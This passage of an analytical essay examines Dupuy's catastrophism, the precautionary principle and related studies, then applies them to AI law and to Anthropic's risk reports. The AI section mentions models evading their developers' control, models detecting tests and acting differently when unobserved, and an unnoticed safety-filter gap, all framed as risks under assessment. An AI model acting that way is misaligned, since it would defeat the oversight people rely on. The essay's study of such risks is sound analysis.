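Dupuy's idea has influenced French writers known as *collapsologists*, who study the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that globalised society was certain to collapse within a few years of 2030, and that people could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy objects that such announcements make the catastrophe more likely because they discourage people from acting. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who thought that people certain of war help bring it about and that people certain of peace become careless.

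In Dupuy's terms, the catastrophe must be *necessary*, meaning that it is part of the one real future, without being *certain*. Collapsologists credit him with the idea that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they regard it as certain, which he calls an absurdity. The subtitle of his 2002 book, "when the impossible is certain", makes the distinction easier to miss.

Declerck and Macraigne (2025) argue in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time* that the dispute is largely unfounded and rests on a misunderstanding on both sides. They suggest another way of thinking about collapse, based on the work of Gaston Berger, who founded the French school of foresight. Dupuy and Grinbaum had criticised that school for treating the future as a set of open possibilities.

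The distinction between necessary and certain also makes the procedure harder to use. Residents would have to think of the flood as inevitable when deciding whether to build a barrier, and as avoidable when deciding whether building it is worthwhile. Some people may manage this, as Stevens perhaps did. But a resident who hears "the flood is inevitable" and concludes that a barrier is pointless has understood the words in their usual sense.

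Another problem is that Dupuy's more democratic version of prophecy may not cure disbelief. A traditional prophet pretends to read a future that he has chosen with his listeners' reactions in mind, and Dupuy notes that the method works best if they are unaware of his choice. In the democratic version, a group or its representatives make the prophecy for themselves, and everyone knows that the fixed future is a convention. This is more honest, but people who find it hard to believe in a flood will not necessarily believe in it just because they have agreed to act as if it were coming.

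A convention can still change behaviour without changing belief, as earthquake codes do, but such codes do not need a new theory of time.

### Spending, stopping and disagreeing

The procedure does not determine how much the region should spend. Suppose the yearly chance of the flood is 1%. A small barrier would cost 10 a year and reduce the chance to 0.1%, while a large one would cost 100 a year and reduce it to 0.01%. Both plans leave the flood a small weight in the future, so both fit the formula. The large barrier lowers the yearly chance by a further 0.09 percentage points, so under expected utility, with value proportional to money, it is worth the extra 90 if the flood would cause a loss of more than 100,000.

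Dupuy and Grinbaum could answer that the procedure is meant to make people take the flood seriously, and that engineers and economists can then work out the details. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the procedure a supplement to cost-benefit analysis. They wanted an alternative, because they consider such analysis meaningless near a tipping point.

It is also unclear when the region may stop treating the flood as a fixed future. The image of the flood has to stay credible, but a barrier that works makes the flood harder to believe in. People may stop paying for maintenance if the parties revise the image to match the lower risk, but keeping the old image would mean publishing something the parties no longer think is true.

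The same problem arises if the danger was exaggerated from the start. Before 1 January 2000, firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computer systems that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary. Dupuy and Grinbaum ask for constant revision without saying what evidence should lead people to abandon an image of the future.

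Disagreement is probably the most serious difficulty. The port's owners may expect a flood of three metres and the residents one of five. Dupuy and Grinbaum hope that taking part in the procedure will bring the parties' views together, but they give no voting rule, deadline or default in case it does not. An opponent of the barrier could block the procedure by refusing to agree. The precautionary principle at least rules out one form of this tactic, which is using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay.

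Even complete agreement about the flood would not stop free-riding, because a town that expects its neighbours to pay for a barrier has a reason not to contribute. The French plan, by contrast, coordinated firms whose interests were already aligned.

Dupuy and Grinbaum's test of success does not exclude bad outcomes. If the parties agree on a three-metre flood, build for it and remain satisfied with their conduct, they have met the test, even if a five-metre flood then submerges the town. In the climate paper, they criticise rule-based ethical theories because "good" procedures can "lead one into an abyss", a criticism that applies equally to their own test.

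The parties also judge themselves, and Dupuy and Grinbaum do not mention an outside body that could tell a satisfied group it had ignored an important danger or people who were absent. By contrast, when the European Commission restricted fipronil without an impact assessment, a court could annul most of its measures.

### Experiments on alarming images

Psychologists can test the negative formula's claim that a repulsive and credible image of the future makes people act. In the largest relevant experiment, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

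One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message. Participants saw pictures and read that people who worried mainly about melting glaciers and rising seas were barely aware of the terrors a young adult might live to see. In another, participants wrote a letter for a young child to read as an adult in 2055, describing what they had done to leave a habitable planet.

The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a message on social media. They also measured effort by letting participants search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight pages.

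The doom message increased sharing the most, by 12.1%. But it reduced tree planting, and it lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. The letter raised policy support the most, by 2.6% across nearly the whole range of initial belief, but it also reduced tree planting. None of the 11 interventions led people to plant more trees than the control group.

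These results count against the idea that a frightening image is enough. People who saw it were more willing to share it but less willing to do tedious work, and it backfired among some of the people Dupuy would most need to convince. Sharing a message takes one click, so it is weak evidence that people would accept the radical changes he has in mind.

However, tree planting may have fallen simply because the interventions that reduced it also took the longest, leaving participants less time. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained, while five other interventions now appeared to increase planting.

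Another of the interventions resembles Dupuy's advice to imagine oneself in the future and judge the present from there. Participants imagined themselves in 2030 and wrote a letter to their present selves about what they should have done. This strengthened belief in climate change even among sceptics and increased policy support among people with moderate to high belief. It did not increase tree planting.

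The participants' initial views also fit poorly with Dupuy's diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated statements such as the claim that action is necessary to avoid a global catastrophe at about 86 on average. Dupuy could reply that they accepted these statements without really feeling their truth, but then the doom message, which was designed to make them feel it, should have produced more effort.

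Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, tested the same 11 interventions with a task in which helping took no more time than resting. Their 3,055 participants, from six countries, could rest for ten seconds or spend them rapidly clicking boxes to earn more money for charity. The clicking required between 50% and 95% of each person's maximum effort. The money went to a climate charity in half the rounds and to a food charity in the other half.

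Two interventions consistently increased effort for the climate, but the doom message and the letter did not. One presented climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect the participants' way of life. The other described recent disasters in the participants' region and asked them to write about how climate change would affect them and their community.

The success of the second supports Dupuy's view that people act when a catastrophe feels real. But Cutler and colleagues' participants read about disasters that had already happened nearby. Institutions could use the same method for floods and heatwaves, but not for the unprecedented catastrophes for which Dupuy designed his procedure.

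The best evidence for putting the catastrophic image before the hopeful one comes from a US study, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), which compared 17 interventions among 7,624 adults. Some participants imagined a bad future that could result from failing to deal with climate change, and others imagined a good future that could result from acting. In each case, they imagined either themselves or a fictional character living in that future.

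Participants who imagined themselves in the bad future showed the largest increase in intentions to act, for example by driving less or volunteering. They also reported more anger and fear and a greater sense of risk. Writing a letter to a child had the second-largest effect, and imagining a fictional character in the bad future also increased intentions. Neither version of the good future was among the six interventions that did so.

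This result supports the doubts about rosy futures raised in the climate paper, although Sinclair and colleagues measured people's intentions, not their actions. It does not support treating the catastrophe as fixed, because the future that motivated people most was one they could still prevent. They were therefore thinking in the branching time that Dupuy wanted to replace.

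## Which catastrophes should count

In the climate experiments, researchers chose which catastrophe people should imagine. A government that took Dupuy's advice would have to choose for itself, and his critics' best objection is that his approach gives it no way to do so. Many actions and many refusals to act could conceivably end in disaster, so people who treat every possible catastrophe as certain have no reason to prefer one action to another.

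### Jonas's rule of abstention

Godard developed this reply in a March 2002 lecture, later printed in Godard and Lagadec (2003), *Crises et précaution*. He was criticizing Hans Jonas, whose ethics of responsibility many people regard as the philosophical basis of the precautionary principle.

Jonas thought humanity could perish in two ways. People might destroy the environment they depend on, or change human beings so deeply that what makes them human would be lost. He concluded that people have an absolute duty to do nothing that could lead to either result. Godard calls this a rule of abstention, under which people may not weigh an action's benefits against a possible apocalypse or ask how likely the apocalypse is. They must treat the mere possibility as a certainty when they decide.

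Jonas did not want people to reason like this about ordinary dangers, such as a chemical spill. His rule therefore works only if they can tell which actions could end in apocalypse. But he also believed that science would always lag behind technology, and that scientists could never foresee all of technology's distant consequences. He wanted scholars to study the future systematically, and people to use imagination and fear to make up for what scientists would miss.

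### Godard's four cases

Godard distinguishes four possible situations:

| Case | Actions that could end in apocalypse | What Jonas's rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | nothing |
| B | very few | those few |
| C | many, but not all | those many |
| D | all | everything |

The rule is useless in cases A and D. Godard compares case D, which may sound absurd, to the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance eventually causes a storm far away. Jonas set no time limit on responsibility, so even a harmless-looking action might begin a chain of events that ends in apocalypse centuries later. If all actions share the same worst outcome, it cannot help anyone choose between them. People cannot stop acting either, because humanity would then die out.

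Only cases B and C leave the rule with something to do, and Godard argues that both collapse into D:

1. Under Jonas's rule, people must treat an action as apocalyptic unless they are certain that it is not.
2. To be certain, they would have to foresee all its consequences.
3. Jonas himself says that science cannot do this.
4. People must therefore treat every action as apocalyptic, which is case D.

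Imagination does not solve the problem. Someone who imagines how one action could end in disaster has not shown that the alternatives are safe.

The argument is valid, but a defender of Jonas could give up the first step and apply the rule only where someone has identified a route to catastrophe. A nuclear arsenal has such a route, while an orchard has none that anyone knows of. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 projects have an identified route and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each, while the other 990 each have a hidden chance of one in a million. Stopping the ten would remove about 91% of the danger, so sorting actions this way can be very useful even if nobody can certify that the rest are safe.

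But this weaker rule is no longer the one Jonas proposed. People who follow it accept some possible apocalypses and have to decide what counts as an identified route.

### From Jonas to Dupuy

Godard (2006) later extended his criticism to Dupuy, arguing in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* that several kinds of "catastrophism", particularly those of Jonas and Dupuy, are not self-consistent. Dupuy had written in 2004 that he had given up "precaution" as a lost cause and adopted "catastrophism", a word that moderate defenders of precaution were using to dismiss Jonas's followers as irrational.

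The argument from the four cases does not apply to Dupuy unchanged. Jonas forbids a whole class of actions, so he needs a way to sort all of them. Dupuy asks people to agree on an image of one catastrophe, and they can do that without sorting anything else.

But Dupuy shares the belief that puts Jonas in case D, that research cannot remove the uncertainty about new catastrophes. If he is right, people could imagine how almost any policy might lead to disaster, and nothing in his theory of time favours one of these disasters over another. Only his requirement that the image be "sufficiently credible" protects him from this problem. Without it, his example of the bloodthirsty tiger would count against him as much as against precaution.

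Dupuy therefore has to choose what credibility depends on. If it depends on the evidence, people are judging how plausible each catastrophe is, as officials do when they apply the precautionary principle. If it depends only on what people find easy to believe, the procedure will favour familiar disasters, although Dupuy designed it for unfamiliar ones.

### What became of Jonas's ideas

Godard worried about Jonas's rule because a version of it had entered French public debate. In the contaminated blood case, an official reporting to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, argued that under uncertainty, people should treat a hypothesis as valid until someone refutes it. In a 1998 report, the Conseil described precaution as a duty to prove, given current science, that there is no risk. This version is even stricter than Jonas's because it applies to any damage, not just to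 an apocalypse. According to Godard, the Conseil chose this extreme definition so that it could reject precaution as a basis for medical liability, but many people then took the definition for the real principle.

Catherine Larrère, a French philosopher of the environment, traces a different inheritance. Larrère (2003), in *Le principe de précaution et ses critiques*, finds two basic ideas in Jonas:

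- People have gained technical mastery over nature and now need an ethical mastery over that mastery.
- They face a threat of catastrophe and should reason from the worst case.

She argues that others took up these ideas separately and changed them deeply. The first became a political demand that citizens take part in choices about technology, and Dupuy took up the second.

On this reading, precaution took from Jonas a political idea as well as a bad rule. The political idea suggests that the people who would suffer a catastrophe should help decide whether it counts. Soon after Larrère's article, Dupuy and Grinbaum brought the two back together in a procedure that requires everyone involved to agree on the catastrophic image. People can agree on a danger through public debate without calculating anything. But they may choose the wrong one, and future generations, whom Jonas most wanted to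 protect, cannot take part.

### Early, provisional and proportionate measures

Godard (1998) had already argued that precaution cannot be a rule of abstention. In his view, the new idea in the precautionary principle is that officials should act before scientists have established that a danger exists. Their measures must also be provisional and proportionate.

People who ask whether officials should "apply the precautionary principle" often mean whether they should ban something. Godard points out that a ban is only the most severe of many possible measures. Officials can also monitor a product, fund research, inform the public, require a licence, impose a tax or suspend sales for a time. He thinks four things should determine how severe the measure is:

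- how grave the damage could be, given what scientists know
- how much safety the authorities are aiming for
- what the measure costs, including any benefits people would lose
- how plausible the danger is scientifically

The third factor can justify banning a substance for uses that have a practical substitute while allowing it for uses that do not.

The fourth matters most for the dispute with Dupuy. Godard places precaution between complete ignorance, where there is no hypothesis to act on, and established risk, which calls for prevention. The hypotheses in between range from a bare "what if?" to a danger that theory and observation both strongly support. He thinks measures should become stricter as plausibility rises. During food scares, however, journalists and members of the public often demand the strictest measures when scientists know least.

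Godard thinks this demand comes from people framing the problem wrongly. Suppose that early studies of a chemical leave five hypotheses open, with damage of 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Officials who consider only the worst hypothesis prepare for 10,000. Later research rules out everything above 10, so they relax. The chemical seemed a thousand times more dangerous at first only because nobody had yet refuted the other hypotheses. These officials have also ignored the chemical's benefits, so for them the best possible result is that it does no harm. Godard calls this an involuntary form of catastrophism.

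This mistake would be expensive if officials made it about everything. They have limited money for protection, and if every early hypothesis looks catastrophic, they still have to decide which to deal with first.

Godard's account is much more practical than Jonas's rule, but it does not remove Dupuy's doubts about fitting a measure to an unknown harm. Godard lists four factors but does not say how to combine them. If a danger is extremely grave but barely plausible, the first factor favours a strict measure and the fourth favours a mild one.

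Officials may also run out of time while they wait for a hypothesis to become more plausible. Godard himself describes a North Sea policy that avoided this problem. Governments aimed to reduce synthetic chemicals to nearly zero within 25 years, and naturally occurring substances to their natural levels. Supporters of such policies believe scientists won't learn enough in time to match each control to the damage it prevents. This belief is close to Dupuy's view of uncertainty, yet the governments could act on it without treating a catastrophe as fixed.

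### When precaution forbids itself

Sunstein (2010), in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, makes a similar objection to precaution itself. He counts at least 20 incompatible definitions of the principle and does not object to the weak ones, such as the Rio Declaration's. He criticizes a strong version, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or nature, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

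His complaint is that this version gives no direction at all, because the regulation it requires usually creates risks of its own, which it then forbids. He gives several examples:

- A ban on the pesticide DDT protects birds and people from the chemical, but it may deprive poor countries of their most effective weapon against malaria.
- Long trials protect patients from unsafe drugs, but other patients may die while they wait.
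- A country that rejects nuclear power avoids the risk of a reactor accident but may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the planet.

In a less dramatic case from Godard's lecture, some food companies refused to buy vegetables from fields treated with sewage sludge because they feared customers would worry about unknown toxins. If such refusals spread, towns would have to burn the sludge instead, at about twice the cost, although nobody had shown that burning was safer.

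Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to offer guidance only because people consider only part of what is at stake. They notice the harm a new product might do more readily than the benefits they would lose without it, and they worry more about disasters that come easily to mind. For example, people buy more earthquake insurance after an earthquake and gradually drop it as their memories fade.

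His charge does not apply to the European Commission's version of precaution, which requires officials to examine the consequences of both acting and not acting. Defenders of stronger versions can also avoid the contradiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a version of the principle never recommend against its own precautions. If it does, people must demand stronger evidence of danger until the conflict disappears. Suppose there is field evidence that a pesticide causes serious harm, but only a theory that banning it would cause equally serious harm. If a theory is sufficient evidence, the principle rules out both the pesticide and the ban, but if field evidence is required, it supports the ban.

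### Two disasters at once

The problem is easiest to see if the technology in the earlier payoff table could also prevent a disaster. Suppose that it could stop a deadly epidemic, and that at most one of the two disasters can occur:

| | No disaster | Technology is catastrophic | Epidemic that the technology would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Hold back | 60 | 50 | −1,000 |

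The worst outcome is now −1,000 for both options, so maximin no longer favours holding back. Treating both disasters as certain gives the same result. If the technology is sure to kill people, and the epidemic is sure to kill them without it, an official should expect −1,000 either way.

A defender of maximin could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which are 100 for proceeding and 50 for holding back. The official would then proceed, even if the technology had a 90% chance of being catastrophic and the epidemic was almost impossible. Exact ties are rare, but if one disaster were worth −1,001 instead of −1,000, the choice under maximin would depend on a one-point difference, and nobody can measure disasters that precisely.

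Martin Peterson proposed another rule in 2003. It says that the official must reject any option with some chance of an outcome below a fixed level. If that level is −500, the official must reject both options.

Probabilities do settle the choice. If *p* is the chance that the technology is catastrophic and *q* the chance of the epidemic, proceeding has the higher expected utility when

*p* < (40 + 1,060*q*) ÷ 1,090

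This gives the earlier threshold of 3.7% when *q* is zero. The threshold rises to 8.5% when *q* is 5%, because holding back is then more dangerous.

Rough probability ranges can be enough to apply a cautious rule. If experts put *p* between 0.1% and 3% and *q* between 0.1% and 6%, the lowest expected utility is 67 for proceeding and −3.9 for holding back, so an official who uses the maxmin rule proceeds. Competing disasters therefore defeat only those cautious rules that ignore how likely each disaster is.

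### Whether the charge strikes Dupuy harder

Dupuy's approach does not contradict itself in quite the way Sunstein describes, because Dupuy neither requires nor forbids any action until people have agreed on a catastrophe. Once they have, he advises them to do what would prevent it. But they could have agreed on a different catastrophe and received the opposite advice.

Suppose a government can leave the technology unrestricted, license it or ban it. Without restrictions, there is a 4% chance that the technology causes a disaster and no chance of the epidemic. With a ban, there is a 4% chance of the epidemic and no chance that the technology causes a disaster. Licensing leaves a 1% chance of each. If the two disasters are equally bad, licensing is the best policy, because it halves the total risk. But people who treat the technological disaster as their fixed future will want a ban, and people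 who treat the epidemic that way will want no restrictions.

Dupuy's advice to keep the weight ε of the catastrophe as small as possible does not help when reducing the weight of one catastrophe can increase the weight of another. People could look for the policy with the smallest total weight, but to add the weights sensibly they would have to treat them as probabilities, and Dupuy usually denies that they are.

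Dupuy's theory of time makes this worse because it allows only one future. If the technology's disaster can happen only when the government proceeds, and the epidemic only when the government holds back, that future cannot contain both. People must therefore choose which disaster to treat as fixed before they choose a policy, and that choice largely determines the policy.

In this respect, Sunstein's criticism applies more strongly to Dupuy than to official precaution. A fixed image of one catastrophe works much like the blinders Sunstein describes, except that people put them on deliberately. Officials who apply the Commission's version at least have to consider what their measures might cause. Dupuy could ask the parties to examine those dangers too when they revise the image, but they would then be comparing several possible futures, as in the scenario planning he rejected.

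### What Dupuy can answer

Dupuy's best answer is that he never proposed a rule for ranking options. He wants to change how people regard a threat they already have good reason to fear but do not take seriously. He quotes Jonas, who wrote in the same spirit that a prophecy of doom is made to prevent it from coming true, and that it would be unjust to mock the prophets later because the worst did not happen. A warning of this kind can succeed even if nobody can derive a complete policy from it.

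This answer works well for a few dangers, such as nuclear war. Nobody needs a theory to know that nuclear war counts as a catastrophe, and hardly anyone thinks that preparing for one reduces the risk of a comparable disaster, as a vaccine does. Leaders who vividly imagine such a war may negotiate more seriously. The four cases raise problems mainly when a danger is conjectural or when avoiding it would create another.

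Dupuy can also point out that people who demand plausibility sometimes dismiss real dangers. In the second half of *Crises et précaution*, the crisis researcher Patrick Lagadec quotes Admiral Jacques Lanxade, an adviser to the French president, on a meeting of about 30 officials on 26 July 1990. They considered whether Iraq might attack Kuwait and unanimously ruled this out as impossible. Iraq invaded about a week later.

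If these officials had been asked to treat the invasion as a fixed part of the future, they might have prepared for it. They could also have prepared by asking what France would do if they were wrong, which requires no new view of time. Lanxade's story also does not show how many other attacks officials had correctly dismissed at such meetings. If the government had treated all of them as inevitable, it would have had little attention left for Kuwait.

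If Dupuy's proposal does not rank options, it cannot replace the rules that do. Governments would still need something like proportionate precaution, or a decision rule that uses a range of probabilities, to decide whether to restrict a technology and by how much. Dupuy's method could then help them take the result seriously, which is a useful role but a smaller one than he wanted. Someone must still choose which threats deserve this treatment.

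### Whether plausibility is a kind of probability

Every workable way so far of deciding which catastrophes should count depends on some test of plausibility. Dupuy dislikes relying on probabilities for unprecedented catastrophes, so it matters whether such a test relies on probabilities too.

The philosopher David Resnik thinks we can judge whether a threat is plausible without estimating its probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, for example because the hypothesis is coherent, explains a lot or resembles something that has happened before. A threat can pass this test even if people think it is almost impossible. An official could therefore list the plausible threats without assigning a probability to any of them.

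A yes-or-no test of this kind excludes the bloodthirsty tiger, and it is probably all Dupuy needs to call an image credible, since he allows that a degree of likelihood need not be a probability. But the test gives no way to choose between two disasters that both pass it, as the technology's disaster and the epidemic might.

A ranking by plausibility is more useful, and it is enough if the two disasters are equally bad. If they are not, it may not be enough. Suppose one danger would cause a loss of 1,000,000 but is supported only by a theoretical model, while another would cause a loss of 1,000 and is supported by good field evidence. Officials who can eliminate only one of them, at the same cost, need to know whether the second is more than 1,000 times as likely as the first. To answer that, they have to use relative probabilities, even if they call them something else.

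Alan Randall, whose version of precaution the encyclopedia also describes, accepts this openly. He defines a threat as a *chance* of harm and assesses it by the size and likelihood of the harm, treating the strength of the evidence separately. Officials can then say that a danger seems unlikely but that they have little confidence in this estimate.

Dupuy can consistently reject precise probabilities and still filter which catastrophes count, but he needs some judgements of likelihood to exclude imaginary disasters and to choose between real ones.

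The same filter must apply to the dangers of precaution. When France was debating its Charter of the Environment, business organisations and academic institutions warned that the precautionary principle would block research and innovation. Godard (2004) argues in *Le principe de précaution doit-il être interdit de Charte de l'environnement* that these opponents were themselves reasoning as catastrophists, and that their reasoning failed when they turned to recommending what to do. Their fears seem to have been exaggerated, since Sainteny later found that French lawmakers and courts had rarely applied the principle, even in its restrictive French form.

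## Precaution and Dupuy's alternative applied to advanced AI

French opponents of the Charter feared that precaution would hold researchers back, but Dupuy and Grinbaum were more worried about what some researchers were trying to do. In their nanotechnology paper, they predicted that future engineers would know they had succeeded when their creations surprised them. This prediction fits advanced artificial intelligence (AI) much better than it fit the nanotechnology of the time, which they admitted was mostly new materials whose main danger was toxicity.

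### Engineers surprised by their creations

Dupuy and Grinbaum took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who lectured on self-reproducing machines in 1948. He conjectured that above a certain level of complexity, it is simpler to describe an object's structure than everything the object can do. An engineer then has to build the structure first and find out what it does, instead of choosing a behaviour and designing a structure to produce it. Dupuy and Grinbaum thought engineers would be tempted to set off such processes, and that people would then lose control of their creations "by design" rather than through error or terror.

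Developers of large language models work in roughly this way. A model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. In a *training run*, computers change these numbers step by step until the network predicts text well and, later, completes tasks well. The developers choose the data and the goals, but they do not write the rules the finished model follows, and they discover many of its abilities only by testing it.

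Some results of a training run are predictable, however. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast how well its model GPT-4 would predict text, based on runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Specific abilities are harder to forecast than this average performance. "By design" is also too strong, since developers want useful surprises but regard a loss of control as a failure.

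In 2023, Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed giving language models the special oversight that biologists use for research that could help someone make a weapon. This is a fairly conventional form of risk management. Neither Grinbaum nor Dupuy seems to have applied ongoing normative assessment to AI, so any account of what it would imply for AI is a reconstruction.

### Laws and proposals

Dupuy's diagnosis is easier to test, because governments and campaigners have produced several measures against the dangers of advanced AI. If he is right, even the cautious measures should amount to calculating risks.

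| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | law since 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025 | mostly risk assessment, with some bans |
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | developers disclose how they assess risk |
| White House accord | voluntary, signed by six companies in September 2026 | companies control themselves |
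| Statement on Superintelligence | public appeal from October 2025 | those who want to build it must first convince scientists and the public |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | US bill from September 2026, not passed | a ban on certain kinds of system |

The European Union's AI Act fits Dupuy's diagnosis best, at least in its definitions. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, a notion that Dupuy thinks fails for new catastrophes.

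The Act treats the most powerful models differently. Officials presume that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and nobody has to estimate a probability first. A developer who thinks a model is harmless may present arguments to show it, so the burden of proof on this question lies with the developer. Once a model is in the category, its developer has to assess and reduce the risks, which requires considering their probability and severity.

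The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, also mentions the precautionary principle by name. Developers who sign its safety chapter recognise the principle's importance for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and agree to consider where current trends are heading. They therefore agree to look beyond observed harm, though still as part of a risk assessment.

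California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed behaviors, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess these risks and report serious incidents to the state, but they do not need state permission to train or release a model.

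This law requires developers to show their reasoning but leaves them to decide how much danger is acceptable. It involves no calculation of risk and does not shift the burden of proof. The word "foreseeable" also excludes catastrophes that nobody can describe beforehand, a limit shared by every rule that depends on recognising a danger.

The other American measure already in operation requires less. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026. These cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

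The two proposals for a ban are much closer to the Wingspread statement. Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised, want to prohibit AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would end only once there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. This rule doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a disaster. It also gives the public a say on matters other than safety, so critics would not have to present every worry about a technology as a risk, as Dupuy complained in 2004 that they had to.

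But the consensus condition becomes a problem if Dupuy is right about objective uncertainty. If research can never settle whether a superintelligent system is safe, scientists will never reach the required consensus, and a temporary prohibition becomes permanent. A few determined sceptics could have the same effect, depending on what counts as "broad" consensus. Henry and Henry criticised officials who refused to act until the science was conclusive, and this rule also makes policy wait on an unresolved scientific dispute, though its default is caution. Supporters can reasonably reply that a mistaken prohibition can be lifted later, while a mistaken release may be irreversible.

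Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Officials would have to decide whether a system has those traits rather than estimate how likely it is to cause harm. This avoids Dupuy's objection to probabilities but creates a problem of definition. An article in *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

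Dupuy's claim that precaution generally comes down to cost-benefit analysis therefore fits much of existing AI law and company practice, but not the proposals. This may be because legislators find it difficult to pass a measure without weighing its costs. If so, Dupuy describes existing institutions better than he describes the principle.

His charge about the *kind* of uncertainty has more support. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 governments back, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to protect people. Bengio and his colleagues thus treat the uncertainty as a gap in knowledge that science will close, but possibly too late to inform the decision. In that case, the uncertainty might as well be objective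 for the people deciding.

The first edition of that report (January 2025) mentions two ways out of the dilemma. Developers can agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, which leaves the burden of proof with those who suspect a danger. Alternatively, governments can require evidence of safety before a release, which moves the burden to the developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried a version of the first approach.

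### A company that assesses its own risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is largely an argument about likelihoods. Its section on *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, rests on numbered claims, including that the "expected harm" from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The report's arguments about automated research and chemical and biological weapons are less formal, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out.

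Dupuy would recognise this as an insurer's reasoning. But the company also lists reasons its estimates could be wrong that resemble his own. Relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which would be a tipping point. Models may detect tests more often than the company thinks, so their behaviour in tests could be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. One of the numbered claims is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. Nobody can establish that by calculation, because a threat missing from the list has not been assigned a probability.

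According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has already found one such blind spot, a gap in a safety filter that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Further checks could correct this ignorance, as they could the engineer's false belief about the bridge.

The same commentary notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because models did so well on the company's best tests that the results revealed little. The company became less certain as its models improved, as Dupuy and Grinbaum would have expected.

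METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's previous report, from February. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. The report relied partly on a small survey about how the company used its own model, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of evidence that appeared later, such as its own tests.

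That review is a modest reason not to judge by results. The company's conclusion was probably right, and someone who looked only at the outcome would have found nothing to criticise. METR criticised the reasoning because it could lead to a wrong conclusion about the next model.

The review of the August report's section on misalignment was harsher. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If that explanation is right, the low risk offers little reassurance about a more capable model. They based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the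 review but removed nothing from it.

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company declared that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

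Declaring a threshold met before the evidence has arrived is a clear case of precaution. It also partly resembles Dupuy's approach, because people inside the company treated a future state as real enough to change a present classification, though they did not treat that future as fixed.

It is less clear how much the declaration changes, because crossing the threshold does not appear to oblige Anthropic to stop training. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, complained that the third version of the company's safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

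The filing's forecast may also be self-fulfilling. People who read that a company expects faster progress may be more willing to buy its shares, and the company can spend their money on achieving it. This is close to the loop between forecast and future that Dupuy calls projected time. Here the loop could speed up the development that the threshold was meant to guard against.

### Whether developers believe the warnings

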